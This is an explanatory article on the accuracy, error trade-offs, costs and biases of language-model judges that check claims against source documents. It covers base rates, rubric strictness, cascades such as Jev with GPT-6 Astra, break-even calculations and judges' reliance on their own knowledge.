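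5. The claim passes only if it reaches the highest verdict level, "Confirmed".

The formula is a form of Bayes' rule that starts from even odds:

odds that the claim is supported = 1 × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

Each r is a likelihood ratio for one answer. It is above 1 if the answer supports the claim and below 1 if the answer counts against it. The system limits the size of each ratio so that no single answer can decide the verdict, and it counts evidence from the same origin only once.

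On all 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact, GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 79.51%, tying the top of the leaderboard. It beat Reader A by 1.66 points and Reader B by 2.17, and both leads were statistically significant. Hobbs and Hinson tested Reader C alone on a sample of 2,992 claims, where GauntletScore's lead was only 0.37 points and could easily be due to chance.

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore through their company, Genstrata, and keep its code, its prompts and the identity of its readers secret. To avoid biasing the results in their product's favor, they froze the system before the test, committed to a stopping plan in advance and ran every claim once. But each reader's solo score comes from a single prompt they wrote, and a better prompt might have raised it.

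The table shows the results on the sample in per cent, averaged over the eleven datasets.

| Judge | Keep rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Reader B | 89.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| Reader C | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |

Readers A and C are one point apart in balanced accuracy, but Reader C wrongly rejects almost twice as many supported claims as Reader A and accepts about a third fewer unsupported ones.

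GauntletScore falls between them because it requires two readers to agree. It accepts 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than Reader C and rejects 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Both differences are statistically significant, but they offset each other, so the balanced accuracy is almost the same. The rule seems sensible, since Readers A and B were right in 144 of the 175 cases in which they together overruled Reader C.

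Error rates differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On the full test set, Reader A kept 97% of the supported news summaries in AggreFact-CNN but caught only 37% of the unsupported ones. On the chatbot answers in FactCheck-GPT, it kept 79% and caught 84%. It was much more lenient on the news summaries, even though the prompt and threshold were the same.

### A filter for 10,000 texts

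Suppose a developer has 10,000 generated texts, of which 500 are bad, and uses a judge to decide which to keep. A judge with Reader A's rates keeps 8,664 texts, of which 161 are bad. One with Reader C's rates keeps 7,674, of which 102 or 103 are bad.

Most of each reader's rejections are wrong. Reader A rejects 339 bad texts and about 998 good ones, so about 25% of its rejections are correct, compared with about 17% for Reader C.

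The next table repeats the calculation with 1% and 20% of bad texts.

| Share of bad texts | Judge | Texts kept | Bad texts among them | Good texts rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Reader A | 8,893 | 32 | 1,040 | 6% |
| 1% | Reader C | 7,911 | 20 or 21 | 2,010 | 4% |
| 5% | Reader A | 8,664 | 161 | 998 | 25% |
| 5% | Reader C | 7,674 | 102 or 103 | 1,929 | 17% |
| 20% | Reader A | 7,804 | 644 | 840 | 62% |
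| 20% | Reader C | 6,786 | 410 | 1,624 | 49% |

These figures are only an illustration. The rates are averages over eleven very different datasets, and most of the items were single claims rather than whole texts. The calculation also assumes that the rates stay the same as bad texts become rarer, although better models make subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch.

The share of bad texts, called the base rate, affects the two judges in the same way. If u is the base rate, then

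odds that a rejection is correct = [catch ÷ (1 − keep)] × [u ÷ (1 − u)]

The first factor depends only on the judge. It is 6.5 for Reader A and 3.9 for Reader C, so Reader A's rejections are more often correct at any base rate. A similar calculation shows that, at any base rate, the texts Reader C keeps include a smaller share of contradictions than the texts Reader A keeps.

The base rate does change how many good texts are lost for each extra bad text removed. When 5% of texts are bad, switching from Reader A to Reader C removes about 59 more bad texts and loses 931 more good ones, or about 16 good texts for each bad one. The ratio is 83 to 1 when 1% are bad and a little over 3 to 1 when 20% are. Reader C is the better choice only if a bad text does more harm than losing that many good ones.

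This choice is implicit in balanced accuracy, which gives a percentage point of keep rate the same weight as a percentage point of catch rate. When 5% of 10,000 texts are bad, one point of keep rate is 95 good texts and one point of catch rate is 5 bad ones, so the score weights a bad text 19 times as heavily as a good one. For a developer who considers a bad text only five times as important, Reader A is the better filter despite its lower score.

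The share of unsupported claims varies widely across the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. It is 8% in RAGTruth and 77% in REVEAL, which contains steps in models' reasoning. Reader A caught a similar share of the unsupported claims in both, 79% in RAGTruth and 81% in REVEAL. But we calculate from its published rates that about 48% of its rejections were correct on RAGTruth, compared with 98% on REVEAL.

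The same effect limits tools that look for invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a reference was genuine and its details correct, a different task from checking a text against its context. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the false references and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones. At those rates, 72% of its flags would be correct if 30% of references were false, but only 11% would be correct if 2% were false, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

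Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the false references and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were false, 16% of its flags would be correct, a higher share than for Opus. Small open-weight Qwen3 models flagged over 95% of all references, so their high catch rates don't show that they could tell false references from genuine ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that a cheap model can be expensive to use because someone has to check nearly every reference by hand.

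### Equal scores, different hallucination rates

The kinds of mistakes a judge makes also matter when its verdicts are used only to calculate a reported rate, not to filter texts. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined five judges on LLM-AggreFact's development data. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the arithmetic applies to any judge.

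GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had almost the same average balanced accuracy. Godbole and Jia found that, of the claims at least one of the two rejected, both rejected less than 65% on nine of the fourteen datasets, and less than 50% on five. A developer using them to study a model's mistakes would therefore have seen a rather different set with each judge. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted 53% and rejected 67%.

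On a set of interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo and a version of MiniCheck built on the RoBERTa model both had a balanced accuracy of about 69%, but they gave very different estimates of how often a system made unsupported claims. Human annotators found 19% of one system's claims unsupported, while GPT-4-turbo found 6% and MiniCheck 31%. When a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole summary, the annotators failed 49% of summaries, GPT-4-turbo 19% and MiniCheck 79%.

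Because the two judges had almost the same balanced accuracy, both would understate a difference between two systems by about the same amount. But GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 4% of supported claims and MiniCheck 25%, so a system that made only supported claims would appear to have an error rate of about 4% with the first judge and 25% with the second. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often a judge rejects supported claims and accepts unsupported ones on similar texts.

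This supports the view of Collot and colleagues that balanced accuracy is the right measure for comparing models. They simulated 100,000 cases in which a researcher chose one of three judges to rank five models. In 75% of cases, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that balanced accuracy doesn't fully describe a judge's errors, and that a safety team may care much more about catching violations.

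Godbole and Jia also found that the judges tended to accept unsupported claims that shared many two-word sequences with the document, and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. A low keep rate can therefore do harm beyond the number of good texts lost, because the rejected ones may be those that paraphrase the most.

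The way a judge processes a document can change the kinds of mistakes it makes. When Godbole and Jia had Bespoke-MiniCheck process documents in pieces, as MiniCheck-FT5 does, its average balanced accuracy fell by less than a point. But on the Wikipedia claims in WiCE, the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 84% to 64%, while the share of unsupported claims it caught rose from 86% to 90%.

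### The rubric can matter more than the model

A judge that is too strict or too lenient may not need to be replaced with another model. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) kept the same judge and changed its rubric, the written criteria it applies. They first asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a plain verdict on 160 RAGTruth answers, half of them faithful. They then gave it lists of general checks written by another Claude model, and an answer had to pass every check on the list.

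| Rubric | Keep rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

The first two rows come from the same model and have nearly the same accuracy, but their error rates differ. Adding more checks led the model to reject many good answers and catch few additional bad ones. One check, which prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, by itself failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

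The rule for combining the checks also mattered. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it no longer had to reject an answer because of one doubtful point, and it kept 75% of the faithful answers.

In another test, on computer security reports, hand-written checks passed at least 96% of the correct reports. Checks written by a model passed at most 8%, mostly because they included requirements that were not in the task. Three Claude models of different sizes gave nearly the same results with the same checks. One model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports, but its accuracy would still be 89% on a test set in which 90% of the reports were flawed. Developers often build such sets by planting errors, so they can easily mistake a judge that rejects almost everything for a good one.

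These results also weaken the comparison between Readers A and C. Hobbs and Hinson counted a claim as supported if the reader gave it a probability of at least 0.5. A higher threshold would make Reader A stricter, and its catch rate might approach Reader C's. A fairer test would set both readers to the same keep rate and compare how many unsupported claims each catches. If Reader A caught as many as Reader C, it could be used instead.

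### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses language models to check the tools' output for faults. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of these judges, each looking for one kind of fault. Only one checks for ungrounded claims. The others monitor qualities such as student safety, excessive praise and reading level, so the case shows how to manage false alarms rather than how well models check texts against a context.

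The judges reported far too many failures. Over six months they reported 140,000 in 2.5 million checks, and a second model disagreed with 94% of those failures. One vendor's upgrade of the judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the texts had not become worse.

The company made three changes. It ran most judges several times on each text, up to five, and raised an alarm only if the text failed every run. It chose a model separately for each judge. It also made the rubrics more lenient, for example by telling a judge to pass a text if the violation was debatable.

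The team compared the old and new judges on 2,482 invented test cases. Total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, or from 0.6% to 49% of the total.

The figures probably overstate this improvement. The team chose the new settings using the same cases it tested them on, and it checked the old flags partly with automatic rules but the new ones entirely by hand. All the new judges caught every case in a separate set of 570 severe failures, but the team had deliberately made those failures obvious. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the new judges missed.

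Requiring several runs to agree removes fewer false flags than it would if the runs were independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good texts, three independent runs will all flag only about one good text in 8,000. For three of MagicSchool's judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%. The rule can also miss bad texts that a single run would catch. If each run independently catches 80% of bad texts, all three will catch the same bad text only 51% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubrics produced most of the improvement.

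MagicSchool could accept missed failures because analysts used these judges only to find where the products might need changes. Other safeguards protected students in real time. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be unsuitable for a system that moderates content directly.

### Which errors a use can tolerate

If a cheap judge and an expensive one have nearly the same balanced accuracy, the cheap one can probably replace the expensive one for ranking models, provided that its error rates don't vary much between those models. The two judges may still report different hallucination rates. In the example where 5% of the texts are bad, Reader A would report a rate of 13% and Reader C 23%.

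A strict judge is usually better for filtering training data. To keep 10,000 texts, a developer would have to generate about 11,500 with Reader A and 13,000 with Reader C. The final set would contain about 186 bad texts with Reader A and 134 with Reader C, a reduction that justifies generating the extra texts if doing so costs little. The developer should still read some of the rejected texts, because a judge that wrongly rejects paraphrases could leave a training set full of copied wording.

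When a judge blocks answers, whether it should be strict or lenient depends on what happens after a rejection. If the system writes another answer, a wrong rejection causes only a short delay, so a strict judge makes sense. If the user gets no answer, a lenient judge may be better unless an unsupported statement could cause serious harm, as in medicine.

If people review every rejection, their time is the main limit. In the example, they would read 1,337 texts with Reader A and 2,326 with Reader C, and they may stop taking the warnings seriously if five out of six are wrong. A lenient judge is the better choice here, as long as another safeguard catches the most dangerous errors.

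Someone who wants to catch only contradictions needs to know how often a judge catches them, measured separately from other unsupported claims. In the legal benchmark *When Citations Mislead?*, GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.2% of the claims that a court decision contradicted and 9.6% of those that the decision didn't mention.

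## What a verdict costs, and what mixing judges saves

A stricter judge is worth paying for only if the errors it prevents would have cost more than the judge does. The judge's bill is the easier of these two amounts to work out. Owners charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and, at a higher rate, for those it writes (output), so

cost per text = claims × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

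The token counts are averages per claim, and a text that the judge checks whole counts as one claim.

The comparison of the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model, supplies the numbers for an example. The requests to Astra averaged 843 input tokens and the replies 10. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so one verdict cost

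843 × $0.00001 + 10 × $0.00005 = $0.00843 + $0.00050 = $0.00893

or $8.93 per thousand claims. Jev cost $0.048 per thousand, which makes Astra 187 times as expensive.

Nearly all of the cost gap comes from the price of input. Astra answered in one word, and output made up only 6% of its bill, although do Rosario and Atef argue that anyone who asks a text generator a yes-or-no question is paying for unnecessary prose. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give Jev's price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output.

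The ratio therefore depends heavily on which general model the buyer would otherwise use. The table applies the formula to several models, assuming 843 input and 10 output tokens for all except Jev, whose requests averaged 1,139 input tokens. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at a fifth of Astra's price. The prices of the two Llama models and GPT-4o come from *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), which recorded what OpenAI and Together AI, a hosting company, charged in May 2026.

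| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | $ per thousand claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 8.93 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 | 2.21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 1.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, hosted | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hosted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Jev | 0.042 | free | 0.05 |

GPT-6 Sol costs about 37 times as much as Jev, not 187 times.

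### What makes the bill grow or shrink

Splitting a text into claims is expensive mainly because the judge rereads the context for each claim. Suppose a text has ten claims of 30 tokens each, the document is 2,000 tokens long and the instructions are 200. Ten separate calls to Astra use 22,300 input tokens, while a single call with all ten claims uses 2,500. The table assumes 10 output tokens per verdict in both cases.

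| Arrangement | Cost of checking the text |
|---|---|
| Ten calls | 22.8 cents |
| Ten calls at the batch rate | 11.4 cents |
| Ten calls with caching | 5.5 cents |
| One call for all ten claims | 3.0 cents |

With caching, the model's owner stores the part of the prompt that stays the same and charges less for reading it again. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text and $1 to reuse it, so caching saves money from the second claim about a document. Only the opening part of a prompt can be cached, so the document has to come before the claim. The prompt that do Rosario and Atef used puts the claim first, so they couldn't have reused a stored document.

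The batch rate is half the normal price, but results take longer. This suits a developer filtering training data or scoring models overnight, but not one checking answers while users wait. OpenAI also sells a fast mode at twice the normal price.

A single call saves less when the texts are short. Rao and Callison-Burch had three general models grade texts such as essays and chatbot replies against lists of criteria, either one criterion at a time or all at once. Grading all at once cut the cost by about 45% for two of the models and 18% for the third. Half of the essays had fewer than 400 words, and most of the other texts were shorter, so there was probably little text to resend for each criterion.

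Reasoning adds output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. At Astra's prices, 500 tokens of reasoning per claim would add $25 per thousand claims and nearly quadruple the bill. Running the judge three times and taking a vote triples the bill.

Methods that need no source document can multiply costs in another way. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, describe some that generate K more answers to the same question with the same model and check whether the original answer agrees with them. For an answer of M sentences, one such method makes M × K comparisons. Valentin and colleagues set a budget, then used labelled examples to find the combination of checks that worked best within it. The cheaper combinations often matched or beat single methods that cost much more.

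### When to run a judge on one's own machine

A developer who rents a machine pays by the hour, however many claims it checks:

cost per claim = hourly price of the machine ÷ claims checked per hour

MiniCheck-FT5 checked about 43,000 claims an hour on a processor that costs $0.80 an hour. At full load, that is 1.8 cents per thousand claims, less than half of Jev's price. At a tenth of that load, the cost rises to 18 cents per thousand, almost four times Jev's price.

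The volume at which self-hosting starts to pay is

break-even claims per hour = hourly price of the machine ÷ hosted price per claim

At $0.80 an hour, the machine is cheaper than Astra from 90 claims an hour and cheaper than the hosted Llama-3.1-8B from about 9,400. To be cheaper than Jev, it has to check 16,700 claims an hour, day and night, or about 12 million a month. So a company that pays for a frontier model can save money by running its own small checker even at modest volumes, but one that already uses a decision model can save only at very high volumes.

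Open weights don't make verdicts much cheaper. Perplexity hosts its own open-weight model, Decider, for $0.02 per million input tokens. If a machine that could run its 27 billion parameters cost $3 an hour, it would have to process 150 million tokens an hour, or about 42,000 a second, to match that price. Few companies have that much text to check, so privacy and a model version that doesn't change are better reasons to host Decider than price.

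These costs exclude the staff time needed to set up a model and check that it works. Do Rosario and Atef adapted MiniCheck from its public code for their comparison, and it scored 61.6%, far below its published 75.0% on the benchmark's test set. They couldn't tell whether the model or their adaptation was at fault, so they left MiniCheck out. A company without labelled examples might have used the same setup without noticing the problem.

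### Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims

Do Rosario and Atef took 45 claims from each of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Of these 495 claims, human annotators had marked 297 supported and 198 unsupported. Jev and Astra judged every claim under the same criteria, and Astra had to reply with one word. The table reports balanced accuracy averaged over the eleven datasets and the false-verification rate across all 198 unsupported claims.

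| Judge | Balanced accuracy | False-verification rate | Cost per thousand claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.27% | 23.2% | $0.048 |
| Astra, low reasoning effort | 73.83% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Astra, high reasoning effort | 74.11% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

Astra at low effort scores 0.56 points higher than Jev in balanced accuracy, with a 95% interval from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's. Repeating the test or slightly changing the prompt can move the scores by more than this. When Jev judged the same claims in another run, 7 of its 495 verdicts changed and its score was 0.8 points lower. Astra's score rose by 0.8 points, putting it ahead of Jev, when the researchers listed wrong names as a type of error in its prompt.

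The gap in false verification is much clearer. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra 28. Both accepted 24, Jev alone accepted 22 and Astra alone accepted 4, a split that would rarely occur by chance. But the published figures imply that Astra also wrongly rejected more of the 297 supported claims, 79 compared with 54 for Jev, so Jev made slightly fewer errors in total.

At high reasoning effort, Astra accepted only two fewer unsupported claims, and the bill rose by 20%. But the prompt didn't allow reasoning in the reply, and even at high effort the median number of hidden reasoning tokens was only 21. The test therefore doesn't show how well Astra judges when prompted to work through a document at length, which helped GPT-4o in the FACTS study.

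Both Do Rosario and Atef work at CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim checking and would benefit if cheap judges were good enough. They disclose this and have published every prediction. The sample is also small, with only four unsupported claims in RAGTruth.

### A cascade built on the pair

Since the two judges make different mistakes, combining them might give a developer most of Astra's strictness for less money. Do Rosario and Atef tested this with a cascade, using verdicts they had already collected. Astra's verdict replaced Jev's wherever Jev's confidence fell below a threshold. Jev's confidence was the larger of p and 1 − p, where p was the probability it gave that the context supported the claim.

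Jev has to come first because OpenAI doesn't reveal Astra's probabilities, so nobody can tell which of Astra's verdicts need a second opinion.

Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers chose the threshold on four fifths of the claims and scored it on the remaining fifth. They did this for each fifth in turn, with 200 different divisions of the claims. On average, the cascade sent 29.9% of claims to Astra and had a balanced accuracy of 74.10%, about the same as Astra's. It cost $2.92 per thousand claims, a third of Astra's price.

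Picking the best threshold on all 495 claims instead, and scoring it on those same claims, made the cascade appear to reach 75.82% for only $1.62. The extra 1.7 points came entirely from choosing the threshold after seeing the answers. Developers have reason to distrust any cascade result reported without an explanation of how the threshold was set.

The 29.9% is also an average, mostly of results from two quite different thresholds. In 669 of the 1,000 choices, the best threshold was 0.80, which sends 17% of claims to Astra. In 253, it was the highest available, which sends 65%. With 495 labelled claims, the researchers couldn't tell which threshold was better.

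The share of claims that reach the expensive judge almost completely determines what a cascade can save. If s is that share and the expensive judge costs ρ times as much as the cheap one, then

cost of the expensive judge alone ÷ cost of the cascade = 1 ÷ (s + 1/ρ)

With s = 0.299 and ρ = 187, this is 3.3. A free first judge would barely improve it. The cascade of only decision models that Liu and colleagues tested was so much cheaper because it never called a general model.

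The actual saving was slightly lower, at 3.1, because the claims that Jev was unsure about tended to be longer. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) warn in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that this effect can remove most of the saving. In their example, a system sends 2% of requests to a model that is 25 times as expensive, and appears to cut costs 17-fold. If those requests are 100 times as long as the others, the true saving is less than 1.5-fold.

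### Why choosing at random did as well

Do Rosario and Atef also tested a cascade that ignored Jev's confidence and sent a random 30.9% of claims to Astra. It had a balanced accuracy of 73.36%, cost $2.81 per thousand claims and was no easier to distinguish from Astra than the confidence-based cascade was.

Jev scored 73.27% and Astra 73.83%, so choosing between their verdicts at random should give a score between the two, roughly matching Astra. Using Jev for everything would also have roughly matched Astra, for $0.048. The cascade costs 61 times as much as Jev alone and scores 0.8 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

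A cascade beats random choice only if the cheap judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Elbakoury and colleagues show why accurate probabilities aren't enough. Suppose a cheap model is right on 90% of requests and gives each one a probability of 0.9. Its probabilities are accurate on average, but they are the same for every request, so they can't be used to choose which ones to pass on. If the expensive model is right 99% of the time and the target is 98%, the expensive model has to handle 89% of the traffic. At 25 times the price, the saving is only 1.12-fold. In their test, a trained router was right 96.28% of the time, compared with 96.32% for random mixing at the same cost.

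Jev's confidence gives some indication of whether its verdict is correct. A randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time. At each of six budgets, using confidence to choose which claims to send to Astra beat choosing at random by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but the confidence thresholds were set on the same claims used to test them, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the cascade could send Astra exactly the 100 claims that Jev got wrong, Astra would correct only 34 of them, and the cascade would reach 82.9% for $1.60.

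### Why the cascade lets more through

The cascade accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, against 14.1% for Astra and 23.2% for Jev. It keeps Jev's verdict on most claims, including unsupported ones that Jev accepts with high confidence. Sending 30.9% of claims to Astra at random would result in accepting about 20.4% of unsupported claims, so the confidence threshold does little to reduce these errors.

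The highest threshold lowers the rate to 13.6%, slightly below Astra's. It sends 65% of claims to Astra and costs $6.43, which reduces the saving to 28%. The 28% figure also comes from a threshold that was tested on the same claims used to choose it.

A developer whose main worry is unsupported claims could instead have Astra recheck every claim that Jev accepts, and keep only those that both accept. A developer who worries more about losing good claims could have Astra recheck Jev's rejections. The study didn't test either rule, but the results can be calculated from its published counts. The cost estimates assume that rechecked claims are of average length.

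| Rule | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per thousand claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 82% | 23% | $0.05 |
| Astra alone | 73% | 14% | $8.93 |
| Astra rechecks what Jev accepts | 69% | 12% | $5.26 |
| Astra rechecks what Jev rejects | 86% | 25% | $3.76 |

Having Astra recheck only the claims Jev accepts gives a stricter filter than Astra alone and costs 41% less, though it rejects a few more supported claims. The saving depends on how many claims Jev rejects. If only 5% of the claims were unsupported, Jev would accept about 79% of them, and the saving would fall to about 20%. It would then cost less to have Astra recheck the claims Jev rejects.

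### Wrong in the same places

When two judges share an error, no rule for combining their verdicts can correct it. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 claims. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on about 22.

Rao and Callison-Burch examined shared errors more closely, on a related task. They compared the decision models Jev and Decider with three of the cheaper general models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models applied written criteria to chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, essays, conversations and other texts, for a total of 5,003 judgments that people had also made. The general models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but each decision model was significantly less accurate than a general one in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

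The researchers then checked how the three general models had answered on 84 of Jev's most confident errors, all on criteria with graded levels. Of the 252 answers, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's error. Judges can share a wrong answer because they all tend to give low grades, so the researchers also counted how often each general model gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and the same correct grade. Based on those counts, they would have expected 50% of the answers to repeat Jev's error. The general models repeated 87% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

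A cascade keeps these errors because it uses the second judge only when the first isn't confident. But using the second judge on them would rarely have helped. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, and those that started with Decider by at most 1.7. When the second judge was a more expensive model from one of the same three companies, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.7 points.

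On most of the nine sets of texts, a cascade as accurate as the best general model cost less than half as much.

It isn't clear why models of such different design share so many errors. They may have learned from similar data. Decider's published training code, for example, uses an OpenAI model to label some of its examples. The human graders may also have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, in which case every judge would miss them. And some of the errors may not be errors. Jev made 72 confident errors on texts with several human graders, and the graders disagreed with each other on 62 of them.

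Checking a claim against a document depends less on taste than grading an essay does, so the 96% may not apply to it. But the 66 errors that Jev and Astra share suggest that shared errors are still a serious problem. They affect cascades and also votes, such as GauntletScore's rule that two readers must agree on a contradiction. A second judge is most useful if it is right where the first is wrong, and a developer can find this out only by comparing the two judges' errors on labelled examples.

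### When a dearer judge pays for itself

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose adding the price of errors to the cost of using a model. For medical diagnosis, they estimate that price from malpractice lawsuits. A lawsuit costs about $500,000, and they put the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one at about 1 in 1,500. Each error therefore costs about $333, not counting the harm to the patient.

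They tested models from 2025 on difficult mathematics problems and found that a single large model often beat a cascade when a mistake cost as little as $0.10. They conclude that anyone automating meaningful work should usually buy the most capable model. One cascade, however, beat the large model alone until a mistake cost $10,000. Its first model, Llama-3.1-405B, was fairly weak, but the cascade was good at detecting when that model was unsure.

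Their conclusion assumes that the more capable model makes fewer errors. Jev made 100 errors and Astra 107, so Astra can be worth its price only if accepting an unsupported claim does more harm than rejecting a supported one.

Let F be the cost of accepting an unsupported claim, R the cost of rejecting a supported one, and u the share of claims that are unsupported. For each claim, switching from Jev to Astra adds $0.0089 in fees. It prevents 9.1% of unsupported claims from getting through, but rejects another 8.4% of supported ones. Astra therefore pays for itself if

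0.091 × u × F > $0.0089 + 0.084 × (1 − u) × R

The table shows how large F has to be.

| Share of unsupported claims | If R is zero | If R is $0.10 | If R is $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the study | $0.24 | $0.38 | $1.63 |
| 5% | $1.95 | $3.71 | $19.55 |
| 1% | $9.77 | $18.94 | $101.44 |

R is close to zero for a developer who can cheaply generate another training example, and might be $1 if a person has to spend a minute or two reviewing each rejection. A publisher who pays for such reviews and expects 5% of claims to be unsupported should choose Astra only if each unsupported claim that gets through does at least about $20 of damage. The damage could easily be greater than that in a hospital, and would probably be less in a shop's product search.

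Fees account for only about a tenth to a seventh of the amounts in the last column. The rest is the cost of supported claims that Astra rejects but Jev doesn't. A developer should therefore first try raising Jev's acceptance threshold, which makes it stricter without adding to the fees.

The same calculation works for any two judges whose error rates are known. It matters most when the error rates are close but the prices differ widely, as with GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini on ProfBench, or the RAIM panel of small judges and the frontier judge it was compared with. If the more expensive judge rejects no more supported claims than the cheaper one, it pays for itself when the extra fee is less than the number of additional unsupported claims it stops multiplied by the damage each would do.

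### How long these prices will hold

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

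Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also found that the cost of running whole benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, so someone who always buys the newest model may not pay less.

Astra now costs 187 times as much as Jev. If the price of judging fell 13-fold a year, a model as good as Astra would cost what Jev does now in about two years. If it fell 5-fold a year, that would take a little over three years. These dates are rough, because none of the tests behind the estimates involved checking a text against a document.

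Cheap judges get cheaper too, so expensive judges may still cost many times as much. Less than three weeks after TypeSafe announced Jev, Perplexity released Decider 1.1 at less than half of Jev's price. With requests of the same length as Jev's, Astra would cost about 390 times as much as Decider. This ratio depends on both models' prices on a particular day, so developers should recalculate it before they buy.

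Costs fall more slowly for those who own their hardware, unless they also change models. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 49% a year. A company that keeps the same judge so that its results are repeatable will see its costs fall at roughly that pace, and only when it replaces its chips.

Lower fees will also change the break-even table unevenly. If Astra's price fell 13-fold and Jev's stayed the same, the $1.95 in the 5% row would drop to 14 cents. The $19.55 would drop only to about $17.70, because cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of rejecting good claims.

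## Known biases and failure modes

The average error rates used so far hide patterns in the kinds of text a judge gets wrong. A judge's verdict can depend on irrelevant things, such as whether the judge already knows a fact or which company's model wrote the text. These biases can distort rankings and filtered training data. Researchers have found some of them in checks against a context, but others only in tests where the judge picks the better of two answers, and those may matter less here.

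### What the judge already knows

A judge should use only the context as evidence, but a language model has learned many facts in training. If a summary adds a true fact that the source doesn't contain, the judge may accept it because it matches what the model learned.

For their benchmark, Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four judges to list every error in a summary, then examined 150 errors that each judge missed. For all four, the most common type was a true statement that the source did not support. In one example, the source describes a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid without identifying the asteroid, and the summary correctly names it as Ryugu.

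Two further tests suggest that the model's own knowledge caused these misses. The researchers turned the added facts into questions and measured the probability GPT-4o assigned to the answers being true, which was close to 1 for most of the true additions. Annotators then replaced the true additions with similar but false ones, such as another British city in place of London, and the judge detected 88.1% of the false ones. The source supported neither version, so a judge that relied only on the source would have treated both alike. Because the researchers had chosen additions that the judge missed the first time, it might have detected some on a second attempt even without the replacements, but that is unlikely to explain such a high figure.

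The open-weight Llama-3.1-405B and the three proprietary judges all had this weakness. It does little harm to someone who only wants to keep out falsehoods, since the additions that get through are mostly true. It matters more to a lawyer who needs to know what a particular contract says. It also makes some tests of judges too easy, because developers often plant errors by changing a name or a date, which creates false statements that judges are more likely to catch.

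Requiring the judge to quote the passage that supports each claim probably makes it accept fewer unsupported claims, because those have no supporting passage to quote. In the FACTS study, GPT-4o accepted far fewer unsupported answers when its prompt required quotations.

### Contexts that conflict with the judge's knowledge

The model's knowledge could also cause the opposite error. If a context contains a false statement, the judge might reject a text that repeats it.

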